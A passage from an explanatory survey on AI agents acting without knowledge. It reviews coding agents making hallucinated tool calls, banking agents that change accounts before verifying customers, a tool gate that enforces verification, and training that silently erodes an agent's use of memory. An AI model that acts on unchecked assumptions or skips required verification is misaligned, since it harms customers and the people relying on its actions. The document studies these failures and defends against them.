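AgentAbstain plants a reason to stop, but agents also run into trouble that nobody planted when they act on false assumptions about their surroundings. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in coding agents, which edit files and run programs to fix software. It writes φ(a) for the set of facts that an action a takes for granted, and calls the action a hallucinated tool call if any of those facts is false in the workspace. For example, one agent tried to import "env" from a module that offers only "Env".

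Of 120,801 tool calls in 4,398 recorded runs, 9,595 (about 8%) were confirmed as hallucinated. Such calls occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Failed runs were also nearly twice as long, which gave them more chances for error, so this difference doesn't show that false assumptions cause failure. Per call, the rates were much closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones. More than 85% of the false assumptions concerned files and folders or the names of Python modules and their contents.

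Agents that recovered from a bad command took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens to correct it. In 30% of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never retried.

Agents can't know something false, so they made each of these calls without knowing what it presupposed. The true rate of acting without knowledge is probably higher than 8%, because the count leaves out lucky guesses. An agent that makes up a file path and happens to be right produces no error, just as deleting a volume without checking does no damage if the volume is idle. The study also doesn't distinguish agents that had never seen the right path from agents that had seen it and used another.

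Most of these assumptions are easy to check beforehand. StateMirror, Shan and colleagues' tool, extracts them from a proposed call and looks them up in the workspace without running anything. When the lookup is inconclusive, it lets the call through. On 2,508 labelled calls, 94% of its warnings were correct, and its overall score implies that it caught about 72% of the hallucinated calls. A check takes about 1.5 milliseconds. In a live trial on 79 tasks, the warnings cut running time by 15.8% and tokens by 11.8%, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before.

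The method works because the checker can detect whether a file exists. It would not help a storage agent that has only the leaky monitor.

### Enforcing the condition at the tool

Some conditions concern the agent's own past interactions, which software can record. In a simulated bank where agents serve customers, an agent must verify a customer's identity before making any change, such as closing an account. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to compare ways of getting agents to obey.

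The results below are for the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with the documents it needed already in its prompt.

| Agent | Tasks with a change before verification | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| model with the bank's ordinary instructions | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| state machine that moves the model through phases | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.016 |
| ordinary agent with a gate on the tools | 0% | 0.490 | $0.022 |

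The state machine was supposed to prevent changes before verification. It checked for verification when the conversation entered its "execution" phase, but the program had to infer the phase, and a wrong inference could let an unverified change through. The gate on the tools intercepts every call that would change something, whatever the phase. If the log contains no successful verification, the gate returns a request to verify instead of running the call.

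None of the 467 changes went through before verification, as the gate's construction guarantees. The more informative result is the gated agent's task success of 0.490, which is statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary agent's 0.462, so on this model the rule didn't make the agent less useful. Lim and colleagues did not test the gate on other models, or with the noisy document search that cut the ordinary agent's success to 0.211.

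#### Whose knowledge the gate relies on

The gate's local state is the log. When the gate lets a change through, it knows that a verification call has succeeded. If such calls succeed only for genuine customers, it also knows that the customer is genuine. The model may know neither when it requests a change, because it can make the request without having checked anything. The gate will turn down such a request.

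As with the storage server that refuses bad requests, only the request is the model's own conscious action. The rule "change an account only if you know who the customer is" therefore holds of the model and the gate together, and does not show what governs the model's choices. The guarantee also depends on the log being accurate. The model itself makes the verification call, so if that call could succeed without a proper check, the gate would open on a false record.

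Written instructions act on the model instead. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the ordinary agent made an early change in 41.7% of tasks. Adding files that describe the bank's procedures cut this to 15.6%, but task success also fell, from 0.250 to 0.156.

An agent can also have a low violation rate simply because it seldom gets as far as making a change. Three small models that Lim and colleagues tried made about one change in every two or three tasks, while the larger models made three to five per task. One of the small models looked up the same customer 27 times in a row. The violation rate also depends on the agent's surroundings. When a different model played the customer, the share of tasks in which Qwen3.5-Flash made an early change fell from 32.0% to 10.4%.

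### How training can weaken the use of memory

An agent whose choices depend on what it has learned may lose that dependence later. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, measures it from the outside. Fix a present observation o\* and two pasts, p₀ and p₁, and let R(p, o\*) be the agent's action probabilities at o\* after the past p. The *behavioural distance* of a policy π is

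d(π) = ‖R(p₀, o\*) − R(p₁, o\*)‖₁,

the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities.

For the storage agent with the monitor that breaks, o\* is silence at hour 2, and the two pasts are silence at hour 1 and a report at hour 1. An agent that always deletes after the first past and never deletes after the second has d = |1 − 0| + |0 − 1| = 2, while an agent that looks only at its latest reading has d = 0.

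If the two pasts call for different actions, an agent with d = 0 has at most a 1/2 chance of acting correctly in at least one of them. If the wrong action also lowers the return by at least Δ, the agent falls short of the best possible return by at least Δ/2 for some mix of the two cases. Galozy proves more generally that the shortfall is at least (1 − ε)Δ/2 if d is at most ε.

#### Averaging policies

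Suppose one policy deletes the volume after early silence and spares it after an early report, and another does the reverse. Both have d = 2. An agent that follows each with probability 1/2 deletes the volume half the time whatever happened at hour 1, so its d is 0. Galozy proves that a mixture's distance is at most the weighted average of its parts' distances, and this example shows that it can be 0 even when theirs are not.

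The second policy is perverse, and mixing does less harm if both policies are sensible. If neither ever deletes after a record on which K idle fails, then no mixture does either. Mixing a careful agent with one that never deletes gives d = 1, and so does mixing it with one that always deletes. The first mixture obeys the knowledge rule and only frees less space, while the second destroys volumes in use. So d measures how much the past affects the agent's actions, but not whether those actions obey the rule. The proof also covers only mixtures of action probabilities. It does not extend to averaging the weights of networks, which engineers often do instead, because a network's choices are not a linear function of its weights.

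#### Further training on lopsided cases

The other result concerns an agent that already uses its memory and goes on learning from cases that are mostly of one type. Let J₀ be the expected reward in the common case, J₁ that in the rare case, and δ the share of rare cases. Training moves the weights in the direction that increases (1 − δ)J₀ + δJ₁ fastest. Let v be the direction in which d shrinks fastest. Galozy assumes that the common case pushes the weights along v with strength at least k > 0, and that the push from the rare case has strength at most L. The combined push along v is then at least

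(1 − δ)k − δL,

which is positive whenever δ < k/(k + L). With k = 1 and L = 9, d shrinks if fewer than one case in ten is rare.

This result is local and conditional, since the common case is not guaranteed to push towards a smaller d. It might do so if almost every volume is idle, because deleting without regard to the early report is then nearly always right.

Galozy tested this on small networks with memory. A signal indicates which of two cases the agent is in, a delay with distractions follows, and then the agent must choose based on an observation that no longer contains the signal. The networks trained on an equal mix until d exceeded 1.90, then on an unequal one.

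| Share of the common case in further training | d afterwards | Distance between internal states in the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.94 | 2.81 |
| 90% | 1.85 | 2.58 |
| 95% | 1.74 | 2.44 |
| 98% | 1.37 | 2.05 |

With a share of 98%, the reward on the training mix stayed close to the maximum, so someone watching only the reward would have noticed nothing. Performance dropped when the proportions were reversed. The second stage also lowered the reward for a right answer but, judging by the top row, this change alone seems to have had little effect. Larger networks did no better.

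The last column shows that the internal states for the two cases moved closer together as the choices did, so the networks were encoding less of the distinction as well as acting on it less. These networks had at most 128 memory units, and it is an open question whether language models lose information in the same way under further training.

### An experiment that would connect encoding to a rule

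An experiment on a small version of the storage task could test encoding, control and obedience to the knowledge rule together.

1. List all the runs of the model environment, and compute the agent's information set for every possible record of readings. This determines where K idle holds.
2. Give the agent every record up to a fixed length and note where it deletes. With two possible readings an hour, there are only 2,046 records of up to ten readings. If the agent never deletes where K idle fails, it obeys the rule on all of them.
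3. Fit a probe that reads K idle from the activations, with the controls described above.
4. Take two records that end in the same reading but differ in K idle. Copy the activations that the probe uses from one run into the other, and see whether the action switches. As a control, copy them between records that agree on K idle, which should change nothing.
5. Repeat all this after further training on lopsided cases.

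If the agent passes step 2 and its action switches in step 4, the encoded information determines whether it complies. If it passes step 2 but its action doesn't switch, its good behaviour depends on something the probe missed, perhaps a cue that happens to correlate with K idle in these records. If the probe succeeds and the agent still deletes where it shouldn't, the fault is in how it chooses actions.

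The records should also separate knowledge from truth. A probe that detects idle volumes could be mistaken for one that detects K idle, because the two conditions usually hold together. The experimenter can give the agent the same silent reading twice, once with a description of the reliable monitor and once with a description of the leaky one. The volume is idle both times, but K idle holds only with the reliable monitor, so an agent that follows the rule deletes the volume only then. Copying the activations from each run into the other should reverse the agent's choices.

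For a language model, the list of 2,046 records would cover only one way of wording them. The same readings in another format, or in the middle of a long conversation, are new inputs, which the experimenter can only sample.
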